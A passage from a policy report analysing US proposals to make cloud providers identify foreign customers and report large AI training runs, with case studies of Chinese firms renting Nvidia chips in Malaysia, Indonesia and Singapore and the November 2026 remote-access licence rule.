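The cluster condition is harder to apply because a chip's speed depends on how it is measured. Morrison Foerster put the minimum cluster at around 50,000 H100s, using Nvidia's headline speed for 16-bit numbers, which assumes sparsity (skipping some zeros). Without sparsity, the minimum doubles to about 101,000 chips. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* notes that the order does not specify the number format either, and measuring speed with 8-bit numbers would halve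 the minimum.

| Number format | Sparsity | Peak speed of one H100 (trillion operations per second) | H100s needed for 10^20 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | no | 989 | about 101,000 |
| 16-bit | yes | 1,979 | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit | no | 1,979 | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit | yes | 3,958 | about 25,300 |

The smallest and largest chip counts differ by a factor of four. The order's reference to a cluster's theoretical maximum supports the smaller counts, but its reference to speed "for training AI" supports the larger ones if developers do not use sparsity in training. On the 16-bit count without sparsity, a cluster of the minimum size would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days at 40 percent utilisation. A customer with 50,000 H100s could complete the same training run in about 58 days, and the provider would not have to report it because the cluster would be below the minimum size.

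The same order set a stricter test for American developers. They had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the size of the cluster, and any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23. An American company could therefore have to report a model that a foreign cloud customer could train without triggering a report. Anyone who acquired a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report it, even if no large training run took place on it.

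In September 2024, the department resolved part of the ambiguity for American developers in a separate proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the proposal measured the cluster "without sparsity", raised the network-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and called for quarterly notifications. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* reports that the department expected no more than 15 companies to meet these thresholds. If the thresholds for foreign cloud customers were similar, providers would probably file only a few training-run reports each year.

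### Deadlines, contents and penalties

A provider would have to report within 15 calendar days of a covered transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to its American supplier, which would have to forward the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines could conflict. If a reseller learned of a training run 40 days after the transaction, it would still have 15 days to report, but the supplier's deadline would already have passed. If the department asked for more information, or the provider discovered a mistake in its report, the provider would have another 15 days to respond or correct the mistake.

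The first part of the report identifies the customer, with much the same details as at sign-up plus the name of the ultimate beneficial owner. The second part gives the training run's estimated number of operations, its expected start and completion dates, and information on training practices, including the main type of AI chip. It also describes how the customer protects the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and lists any security incidents in the past four years in which someone gained unauthorised access to weights or source code.

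The list does not include the number of chips, the location of the data centre or the purpose of the model, although the department could ask for them afterwards. Officials could estimate the number of chips from the total operations, the dates and the chip type if they assumed a level of utilisation. The estimate of total operations is the most useful item for a training cap, and because the list includes expected dates, officials could receive it before training began. That would be an advantage over Egan and Heim's running count, which registers computation only as the customer uses it.

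Much of this information would have to come from the customer. A provider knows which chips it has rented out and for how long, but has no records of its own about, for example, a break-in at the customer's offices three years earlier. It would still have to certify that the report was "true, correct, and complete". Anyone who made a false or misleading statement to the department, or failed to file, could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

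### The department's estimate of the cost

The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 American companies. The lower figure covers a core group of cloud providers. The upper figure adds all 1,812 companies that the Census Bureau counted as telecommunications resellers in 2020. The department thought most of these did not resell cloud services, but it included them all because it had no data on how many did.

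The estimated annual cost ranges from $270,672 to $171.7 million, a more than 600-fold difference. Running and updating the identification programs accounts for about 84 percent of the upper estimate. The department assumed that checking a new account takes a manager about 20 minutes and costs $39, and that each company opens between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that need checking. The lower estimate assumes that 20 companies check 100 accounts each, or 2,000 new accounts a year for the whole core group. This looks very low for a market that four large companies dominate, so the lower estimate is of little use as a forecast.

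The department allowed 20 minutes for an average training-run report too. That might be enough time to copy details from a customer file, but hardly enough to obtain and check a customer's security history. The department put the government's own cost at $409,200, based on 500 notifications, each taking two officials ten hours at $102.30 an hour, but those inputs give $1,023,000. It did not estimate the benefits in dollars, and argued instead that cyberattacks are costly and becoming more frequent.

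### One customer from sign-up to report

Suppose the rule had taken effect, with the interim threshold from Order 14110 and the ordinary 16-bit speed as its technical conditions. Tarnvik, a fictional AI company in Oslo, applies for an account with an American cloud provider in May. The provider asks for its name, address, payment details and beneficial owners. It can check the name and address against a public register and see where the payments come from. Tarnvik names its founder, who holds 40 percent of the shares, as its beneficial owner. If another investor secretly controls 30 percent through friends, the provider has to rely on Tarnvik's answer unless something in the documents gives it reason to doubt that answer.

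On 3 June, Tarnvik signs a contract for 110,000 H100s in one data centre, for 21 days from 1 July. Their combined peak speed is about 1.09 × 10^20 operations per second, just above the minimum for the cluster. Tarnvik says it will train a language model using 16-bit numbers. The run will take about 7.9 × 10^25 operations at 40 percent utilisation and slightly less than 10^26 even at 50 percent, so the provider files no report.

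Here too **the provider relies on what its customer says**. If Tarnvik used 8-bit numbers, the same rental could yield about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold. Since the rule covers transactions that "could" result in a large model, a cautious provider might file a report by 18 June anyway. Another provider might reasonably accept Tarnvik's plan as the best evidence of what would happen. If Tarnvik had said it only wanted to run a finished model for its users, the provider would have needed some other reason to suspect training.

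On 15 July, Tarnvik asks to keep the chips for another 14 days because the model is still improving. The longer training run will take about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which makes the transaction a covered one, and the provider has until 30 July to report it. The provider takes the chip type, rental dates and payment details from its own files, but has to ask Tarnvik about the number format, the security of the weights and any past break-ins. It can check the estimated number of operations against the 92 million chip-hours on the bill, but only by assuming a level of utilisation and trusting Tarnvik about the number format.

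The provider files on 30 July, the last permitted day. The training run passed 10^26 operations three days earlier and will finish on 4 August. Officials can ask for more information, but the provider has 15 days to answer, and Tarnvik will have its model by then. If Tarnvik had rented the same chips through a foreign reseller, the reseller could have waited until 30 July to tell the American provider. The provider could then have waited until 14 August to tell the department, ten days after training ended.

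## Objections to the 2024 proposal and its legal standing since

The Commerce Department took comments on its proposal until 29 April 2024. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), counted 522 submissions. Cloud and software trade groups mostly wanted the department to drop or narrow the identity checks, and privacy groups objected most strongly to the reports on customers. Some policy researchers wanted to keep the checks or make them stricter.

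Even commenters who saw some merit in the proposal disagreed about which half to keep. BSA (2024), a software trade body whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, thought know-your-customer rules could help the government see who was developing the most capable AI models, but preferred other methods for dealing with hackers. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommended starting with customer identification and postponing the AI reports. BSA, the US Chamber of Commerce and a group of 11 associations asked the department to split the rule in two.

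### Skilled attackers can evade identity checks

Hackers could get past the identity checks with stolen identities, hijacked accounts or disguised IP addresses, according to CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024). Some would not need to open an account. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, worked through routers and other devices it had taken over. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cited a finding that intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to spread beyond the first machine they compromised.

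The trade bodies relied heavily on a September 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which found that identity checks were "unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. But according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centres and cloud companies, the committee recommended developing a framework of good security practice first and considering the checks afterwards.

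The trade bodies preferred the proposal's exemption for providers with good systems for detecting abuse, but they doubted that companies would invest in qualifying for it. The Secretary would have no deadline for deciding on an application, and CCIA noted that a provider could not appeal if the Secretary later revoked its exemption.

Feldgoise and Dohmen accepted that identity checks would not stop every attacker, but thought they could deter some and were a necessary first step towards identifying the rest. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) called for stronger enforcement, because the department would mostly examine providers' written procedures. The group wanted each provider to submit a small random sample of its customer checks every year. This would expose a provider that ignored its own procedures, but not a forgery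 good enough to fool a careful provider.

The argument that customers would evade the rules is much stronger for hacking than for large training runs. A hacker may need only a few servers for an hour, which a stolen credit card can pay for. A customer who wants 50,000 chips for two months has to negotiate a contract and pay a large sum, and is more likely to hide behind a real company that disguises who owns it. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, listed networks of shell companies among the likely methods of evasion.

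### Customers may move to foreign clouds

The rule would bind American providers but not their foreign competitors. ITIF warned that law-abiding foreign customers might leave to avoid the scrutiny, and BSA feared that customers would choose a foreign provider that let them start at once over an American one that had to verify them first. The Bureau of Industry and Security had received a similar warning in 2021 about the special measures against particular countries and customers. It replied in the proposal that it had sought to minimise the cost to American businesses.

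Feldgoise and Dohmen shared this concern about the AI reports. They thought allied governments would worry about their own developers' trade secrets, and that both honest and malicious developers might move to clouds outside American jurisdiction. They therefore advised the department not to require the reports until allies agreed to adopt similar rules.

Other commenters wanted to exempt friendly countries. In a joint letter published by CCIA (2024), 11 associations suggested limiting the AI reports to "countries of concern". Voci proposed that, at a minimum, customers from countries with close security or trade ties to the United States be exempt from customer identification. These exemptions might suit a policy directed at adversaries, but they would leave large gaps in monitoring a training cap, which would apply to allies too. They would also give a developer from a rival country a reason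 to rent through a company in an exempt one.

BSA's longer-term suggestion is that developers everywhere report their computing use to their home governments, which would share the information with one another. This is closer to what a cap would need, but it would work only if each government reported honestly on its own companies.

It is hard to judge how many customers would have left. A small customer can change providers easily, but Heim and colleagues had argued earlier in 2024 that few companies could supply enough chips for the largest training runs. The developers of most interest to an inspector may therefore have had the fewest alternatives.

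### Providers cannot see what customers run

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told the department that providers cannot monitor their customers' work and so cannot know when a customer is training an AI model. BSA added that contracts and some local laws restrict providers' access to customer data. It also objected to making providers report break-ins at their customers, since providers generally know nothing about them. ITIF thought banking was a poor model because banks, unlike cloud providers, can see the content of the transactions they report.

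The proposal did not require providers to inspect customers' work, but violations could bring prison sentences, so companies wanted more certainty about how much they had to find out. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked that providers be allowed to rely on a customer's own certification about its model.

BSA proposed that foreign customers notify the government themselves when they used more than a set amount of computing power. The provider would only check that the customer had sent the notice. This would protect customers' privacy, but officials would get the usage figure from the party with the most reason to understate it, without the provider's count of chip-hours to compare it with.

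Feldgoise and Dohmen suggested that providers screen for any use of computing power above a threshold. A provider can do this from its billing records without reading a customer's files. The number of chip-hours sets an upper limit on the size of a training run, even if the provider doesn't know what the chips were doing. BSA acknowledged that this screening would also flag large customers who were not training anything, because providers cannot easily tell one purpose from another.

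### Identity records conflict with privacy law abroad

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a privacy group, argued that the proposal's requirement to keep former customers' details for two years conflicted with the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which often requires companies to delete personal data they are not using. It also argued that the stored records would attract the hackers the rule was meant to deter. Voci feared a wider dispute with the EU, where regulators already distrusted American access to Europeans' data and courts had struck down an earlier data-transfer agreement. CCIA worried that other governments would copy the rule and use it against dissidents and journalists.

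The Bureau of Industry and Security asked about the GDPR in 2021. It wrote in the proposal that it had tried to write rules that would comply with international obligations, either because the law did not protect the information in question or because an exemption applied. It did not specify which information or which exemptions, so providers would have had to work this out themselves.

BSA wanted to cut the retention period to at most 90 days. That would lower the privacy risk but make training runs split across providers harder to reconstruct. If a developer trained a model for 29 days with each of three providers in turn, closing each account as it left, the first provider could delete its records on day 119, about a month after training ended. An investigator who became suspicious when the developer released the model half a year later would find no records at any of the three.

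Americans would lose some privacy too, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that foreign visitors can get American driving licences, so providers would probably ask for passports or residence permits. It wanted providers to destroy their copies of these documents promptly after confirming that a customer was a US person.

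Checking every customer would also cost more than the department estimated. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review, compared with the department's estimate of $39. Banks may well investigate more thoroughly than the proposal required, but even their cheapest reviews cost about 13 times as much. The coalition also counted more than 17,000 American companies in the relevant industry category, over nine times the department's upper estimate of 1,837.

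### American law may forbid the training-run reports

The most serious legal objection concerned an American privacy law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Salgado and Litt (2024) set it out in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, a few days before the comment period closed. Salgado had directed law enforcement and information security at Google, and Litt had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence.

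The act forbids companies that offer the public computer storage or processing to give the government customer records without a subpoena, court order or warrant, apart from narrow exceptions. Cloud providers closely fit that description. Yet a training-run report would give the department a customer's name, address and payment details, a conflict the department had not mentioned. Salgado and Litt noted that a regulation cannot override a statute. The emergency powers behind the proposal also come from a statute, but it is older and more general, and courts ordinarily favor the later, more specific law.

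Obtaining details of the training run might require even stronger legal process than obtaining the customer's name. BSA argued that the number of operations, the dates and the training practices would require a court order, or a warrant if they revealed the content of a customer's communications.

One of the act's exceptions allows disclosure if the customer consents, so a provider might put consent to the reports in its contracts with foreign customers. A court could doubt whether that consent was genuine, however, if a regulation had effectively compelled it. The Center for Democracy & Technology said the exception did not apply but did not explain why. BSA's plan for customers to report themselves would avoid the problem, because the act does not restrict what customers disclose about themselves.

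The objection does not affect the rest of the proposal in the same way. The Center for Democracy & Technology agreed that providers could lawfully collect and keep the identity records, which officials could obtain through ordinary legal process.

### The definition of a reportable model is too vague

The proposal would require providers to report the training of large models with "potential capabilities" that "could" help hackers. The Center for Democracy & Technology could not identify any large model that this would exclude, since even one that only generates text or images might help spread disinformation. Feldgoise and Dohmen thought the definition would cover most recent language models because those models can write computer code.

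The technical conditions the department planned to publish would only partly solve the problem, because a model that did not meet them could still fall under the general definition. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also objected that the department intended to issue the conditions as "interpretive rules", which agencies can adopt without public comment, even though the conditions would determine what providers had to do.

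BSA and the Georgetown researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen favoured a threshold based on computing power, but acknowledged that it would be imperfect. BSA suggested the 10^26 operations in President Biden's order. Feldgoise and Dohmen warned that a low threshold would produce more reports than officials could review, while a high one would miss smaller models with dangerous abilities. They also said developers might split training runs among providers. ITIF expected malicious developers to operate just under whatever limit the department chose.

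Feldgoise and Dohmen also questioned why the department wanted to monitor training at all. They argued that a hacker could use an existing model, as criminals had already done with Meta's freely available Llama 2, and that the harm would depend on how the hacker used it. This is a good objection to a rule against hacking but a weaker one to a training cap, which would apply whatever the developer planned to do with the model.

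### What the revocation of Order 14110 removed

The proposal had never taken effect when President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, so the revocation did not release any provider from a duty. But the department had based different parts of the proposal on different orders, and only one of those orders is still in force.

| Part of the proposal | Order behind it | Position after January 2025 |
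|---|---|---|
| Customer identification and records | 13984 | Order still in force |
| Exemptions and special measures | 13984 | Order still in force |
| Customer checks by foreign resellers | 14110 | Explicit basis revoked |
| Training-run reports | 14110 | Basis revoked, along with the interim threshold |

The department could still try to justify some checks on resellers' customers, because Order 13984 also calls for procedures to verify foreign "sub-lessees" of cloud services. The training-run report is harder to justify, because Order 13984 is about hacking and the emergency statute gives its powers to the president, not directly to the department. The department would probably need a new presidential order or authority from another law to finish that part of the rule.

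Order 13984 depends on the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the president has to renew every year. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025) renewed it two months after the revocation, and its notice with the same title (2026) extended it to April 2027. Both notices still list Order 13984 among the emergency's measures.

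A presidential order therefore still backs customer identification, but a final rule could be challenged in court. CCIA argued that the emergency statute does not cover transactions between Americans, yet providers would have to check American customers to find the foreign ones. It also argued that the statute protects the flow of information across borders, and that the department would be regulating that flow by covering services that deliver web content. The department might answer that it was regulating only foreign accounts and that asking Americans to confirm their status was incidental.

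The revocation separated the two halves of the proposal, as the trade bodies had wanted, but it left the half they liked least. A rule based on Order 13984 alone could tell officials who a foreign customer was and how it paid. **It would not require anyone to report how many operations the customer's training run used.**

### Whether the proposal is still pending

In 2024 the law firm Akin Gump expected the Commerce Department to issue a final rule. The department had apparently not done so by June 2026, when the Center for a New American Security wrote that cloud providers still had no binding duty to identify their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since used its export-control powers to introduce a different rule, on remote access to AI chips.

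The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists the bureau's three most important planned rules, which concern AI exports, copper tariffs and drones. The cloud proposal's absence suggests that it was not a priority, but the bureau may still be working on it, since the list leaves out less important rules.

The federal Unified Agenda, a regular list of rules that agencies are developing, is more comprehensive. It tracks each rule by number, and the cloud proposal's is RIN 0694-AJ35. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), announced in August, separates active proposals from long-term and completed actions, but covers only the period to 31 October 2026. It remains unclear whether the proposal was formally pending, dormant or withdrawn at the end of 2026, since the priorities statement and the agenda's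 announcement are consistent with all three.

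## Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia

While the 2024 proposal was pending, Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips from firms in Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. Journalists have documented three of these arrangements in some detail. The customers were INF Tech, ByteDance and a subsidiary of Alibaba.

All three relied on the cloud loophole. Exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any organisation headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent company there, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). ByteDance therefore could not buy chips for its own data centre in Malaysia unless the exporter had a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company, as TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) explains.

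### INF Tech and 2,300 chips in Jakarta

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced how it came to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced generation at the time. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres put them into 32 racks and sold the racks for around $100 million to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which had already secured a customer in Shanghai, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. A rack of this type holds 72 chips, so 32 racks hold 2,304.

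Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* places the chips with the operator in Jakarta, although PC Gamer writes that they "made their way to China". The location determines whether anyone broke the law, because shipping the racks to Shanghai would have required a licence, whereas lawyers considered it legal for INF Tech to use them remotely from that city. Tom's Hardware adds that some people were still concerned that blacklisted companies might gain access to chips in the same way.

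Aivres, the American company in the chain, also has ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that has been on the Entity List since 2023 over claims that it worked on military supercomputers. Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer, but other accounts call Aivres Inspur's American subsidiary. The difference matters because export rules often depend on the size of a stake. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its blacklists to companies that listed firms own by half or more, a threshold that a one-third stake would not meet. It soon suspended the change, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

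### ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, on a much larger deployment of about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. The systems would contain roughly 36,000 chips in total. Reuters, summarising the report, put the likely cost at more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance planned to use the chips for AI research and development outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide.

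Aolani was running only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, a twenty-fifth of the new cluster's cost. A company of that size would presumably need its customer's money, or loans secured on the customer's contract, to buy it. Someone had made the first payments by March, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Aolani was founded in late 2023 and belongs to a holding structure in the Cayman Islands, where the public generally cannot look up who owns a company.

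Nvidia knew about the arrangement, did not object, and considered it consistent with US export controls. Aolani was one of Nvidia's top-tier cloud partners, which get early access to new chips, but Tom's Hardware notes that this status does not replace an export licence. The figure of 36,000 chips in the March reports is the number planned, not the number in operation.

### Megaspeed and its largest customer

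Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is the best documented of the three providers because Reuters obtained its internal records. It split off in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, and quickly bought $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

The records contain 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 with a total value of about $13.3 billion. That total overstates the company's business because it includes loans, refundable deposits and overlapping transactions. Reuters also could not establish which deals went through, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The entries still show in unusual detail how such a company works.

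Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered most of the hardware, and its main supplier was again Aivres. Speedmatrix's largest orders were for 3,450 servers with H100 chips, 3,066 servers with the later H200, and 249 "modules" of GB300 chips, a newer Blackwell model. These orders come to about 70,000 chips if each server holds eight, as is usual, and each module is a 72-chip rack. The price suggests that the modules are racks, since Speedmatrix agreed to pay about $3.2 million for each, close to the $3.1 million that Indosat paid for each of its racks.

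Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, appears repeatedly as a customer. One entry from March 2025 describes a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 modules, and another describes a deposit of $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out at about $3.45 million per machine, roughly the price of a rack. Customers don't ordinarily leave a deposit equal to the price of the hardware they rent, so it looks as though Alibaba was supplying much of the money for machines that Megaspeed would own. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) also describes a financing link between the two groups.

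Speedmatrix probably placed two of the hardware orders on Apex's behalf. The published entries do not connect the orders with Apex's agreements, but the amounts match exactly. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers, and Apex signed an agreement for 2,248 computing modules. Speedmatrix also ordered 249 GB300 modules, and Apex signed a $1.1 billion supplement for 44,820 petaflops of capacity (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That is exactly 180 petaflops per module, the peak speed of a 72-chip Blackwell rack on 16-bit numbers without sparsity.

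### What investigators suspect

The renting itself was legal. The US is instead investigating whether Megaspeed moved chips into China without a licence, or is a Chinese company in practice despite its Singapore registration, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. If Megaspeed is Chinese in practice, sales to it could have needed a licence even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

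Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling partly because it imported more chips than seemed to be running in its known data centres. This gap is a good reason to investigate but weak proof, since the missing chips might be in storage or at a site outsiders do not know about. Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

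The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a short chronology of the case in November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company together. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. Speedmatrix's order for 249 GB300 modules, placed with Aivres rather than Nvidia, is dated July 2025. It is unknown whether Aivres delivered them.

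The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The listing covers seven companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex, and the department's stated reason is a "significant risk" of diversion. According to *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the department did not find that any diversion had happened, and there were no known criminal charges against Megaspeed. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

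Some banned chips did reach China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang, Megaspeed's founder. But *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) notes that Bloomberg traced a rack at the site to the manufacturer Gigabyte, not to Aivres, and that the firm that pledged the rack as loan collateral described its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation. The site is therefore better evidence of smuggling in general than of smuggling by Megaspeed.

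Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice for any export of high-performance American AI chips, according to Fortune (2025). AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the country's trade ministry was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had sent chips on to other countries. Customs can stop a server that is being shipped without a permit, but it has nothing to inspect when an engineer in China logs in to a server in Malaysia.

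Customer identification could expose a Chinese user of a Malaysian data centre, but it would do little against smuggling, because a chip removed from the data centre is no longer rented through a customer account.

### Whose name would be on the account

**The 2024 proposal would not have covered any of the three providers.** It applied to US persons, and Indosat, Aolani and Megaspeed are foreign companies. Its rules for foreign resellers would not have covered them either, because they seem to have rented out their own machines rather than capacity from an American cloud. Nvidia and Aivres are American, but they sold hardware in these deals, and the proposal applied to rented computing.

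If the providers had kept the same records anyway, Indosat's file would have contained the name INF Tech and a Shanghai address, which is all an official would need to check the customer against the Entity List. Aolani's file would presumably have led to ByteDance just as quickly. Both providers already knew who their customers were, but the American government had no right to be told. It learned of both arrangements by the time newspapers reported them, and possibly earlier from Nvidia.

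Alibaba's arrangement is harder to detect. Megaspeed's customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore-registered company whose name does not indicate a link to Alibaba. The 2024 form asked only for individual owners, and Alibaba is a listed company with many shareholders. Apex might truthfully have answered that no individual owned 25 percent of it and named a local director as the person in control. Alibaba would then not have appeared in the part of the form meant to identify who was behind the account. The Entity List entry for Apex does not name a parent company either.

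Other items on the form would probably have revealed the connection. A provider would have had to record the source of payment, and very few companies can deposit $2 billion. It would also have logged the customer's internet addresses, which might have led to offices in China unless the customer routed its traffic through Singapore. An attentive provider would have noticed the connection, but Megaspeed had little reason to suspect its best customer and stood to lose a great deal of money.

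Megaspeed itself had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to Cheong and Liang. Its records include about $300 million in cloud-services agreements between its Singapore and Malaysian companies. If the Malaysian company ran the servers and the Singapore company dealt with customers, an inspector in Malaysia could have found an accurate file that named Megaspeed as the customer. The inspector would have had to trace the chips' use through at least two more companies, Megaspeed in Singapore and then Apex, to reach Alibaba.

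DayOne, the data centre company that owned the building, had rented 18 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia to Speedmatrix and began ending the contracts after the Entity List announcement, according to ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). A data centre landlord knows who its tenant is and how much electricity the tenant uses. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 18 megawatts could supply roughly 14,000 H100s. DayOne could have estimated the size of the installation fairly well without knowing that any of it was for Alibaba.

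All these files would also have been in Southeast Asia, where an American official generally needs the local government's cooperation to obtain them. In the Megaspeed case, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records and visited Megaspeed with the Singaporean police. Sales records can show how many chips a company bought, but not who rented them afterwards. The November 2026 licence rule is meant to fill that gap by making data centres and chip sellers investigate their customers' ownership.

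### How large a model the chips could train

The Carnegie Endowment judges that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly in Southeast Asia, which is the most specific public claim about what this computing power produced. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* also credits large data centres in the region with helping China's progress in AI, and describes them as a legal grey area. Connecting a particular model with a particular cluster is much harder, because Megaspeed's published entries list servers, prices and dates but no training runs, and Reuters could not establish who ultimately used all of the equipment.

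The size of each cluster sets an upper limit on the computing power available for a training run. The table assumes that every chip worked on a single run, with 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilisation, and that a 72-chip rack has a peak speed of 180 petaflops.

| Arrangement | Chips | Peak operations per second | Operations in 30 days | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Jakarta | about 2,300 | 5.8 × 10^18 | 6.0 × 10^24 | about 500 |
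| Apex and Megaspeed, the 44,820-petaflop supplement only | about 17,900 | 4.5 × 10^19 | 4.6 × 10^25 | about 65 |
| ByteDance and Aolani, as planned | about 36,000 | 9.0 × 10^19 | 9.3 × 10^25 | about 32 |

INF Tech could have trained a substantial model but not one of the largest. The other two clusters could have passed 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, in about one or two months. Real training runs were probably smaller, because developers usually spend much of their capacity on experiments and ByteDance intended to use some of its chips to serve customers. However, if Megaspeed fulfilled its other agreements with Apex, Alibaba would have had considerably more computing power than the table includes.

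None of the three clusters would have met the other half of that order's test, a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, if officials had measured speed as the table does. ByteDance's would have fallen 10 percent short. Even an American provider renting the same machines to the same customer might therefore have had nothing to report about the training run, though it would have had to verify the customer's identity.

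## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if they know that it will rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies to data centres like those in Malaysia and Indonesia, which the 2024 proposal would not have covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had addressed such rentals before, but only in a rule it never enforced and in guidance that covered few cases.

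### Earlier attempts to control rented chips

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and was partly meant to limit China's use of data centres abroad, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). One provision called for a certification that also covered renting out the chips as a cloud service. For shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certification in advance, as JD Supra notes.

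The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In guidance issued the same month, BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a foreign cloud company would use their chips to train a model for a customer headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Suppliers would seldom know this about a model that did not yet exist, so the guidance did little to restrict ordinary commercial training.

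On 31 May 2026, BIS issued further guidance confirming that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever the chips were going. That requirement dates from November 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing* (2026), and some exporters may have thought it had lapsed along with the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS did not order data centres to stop using chips they had received without the necessary licence, but it limited this leniency to "bona fide operators", a term it did not define (Holland & Knight, 2026).

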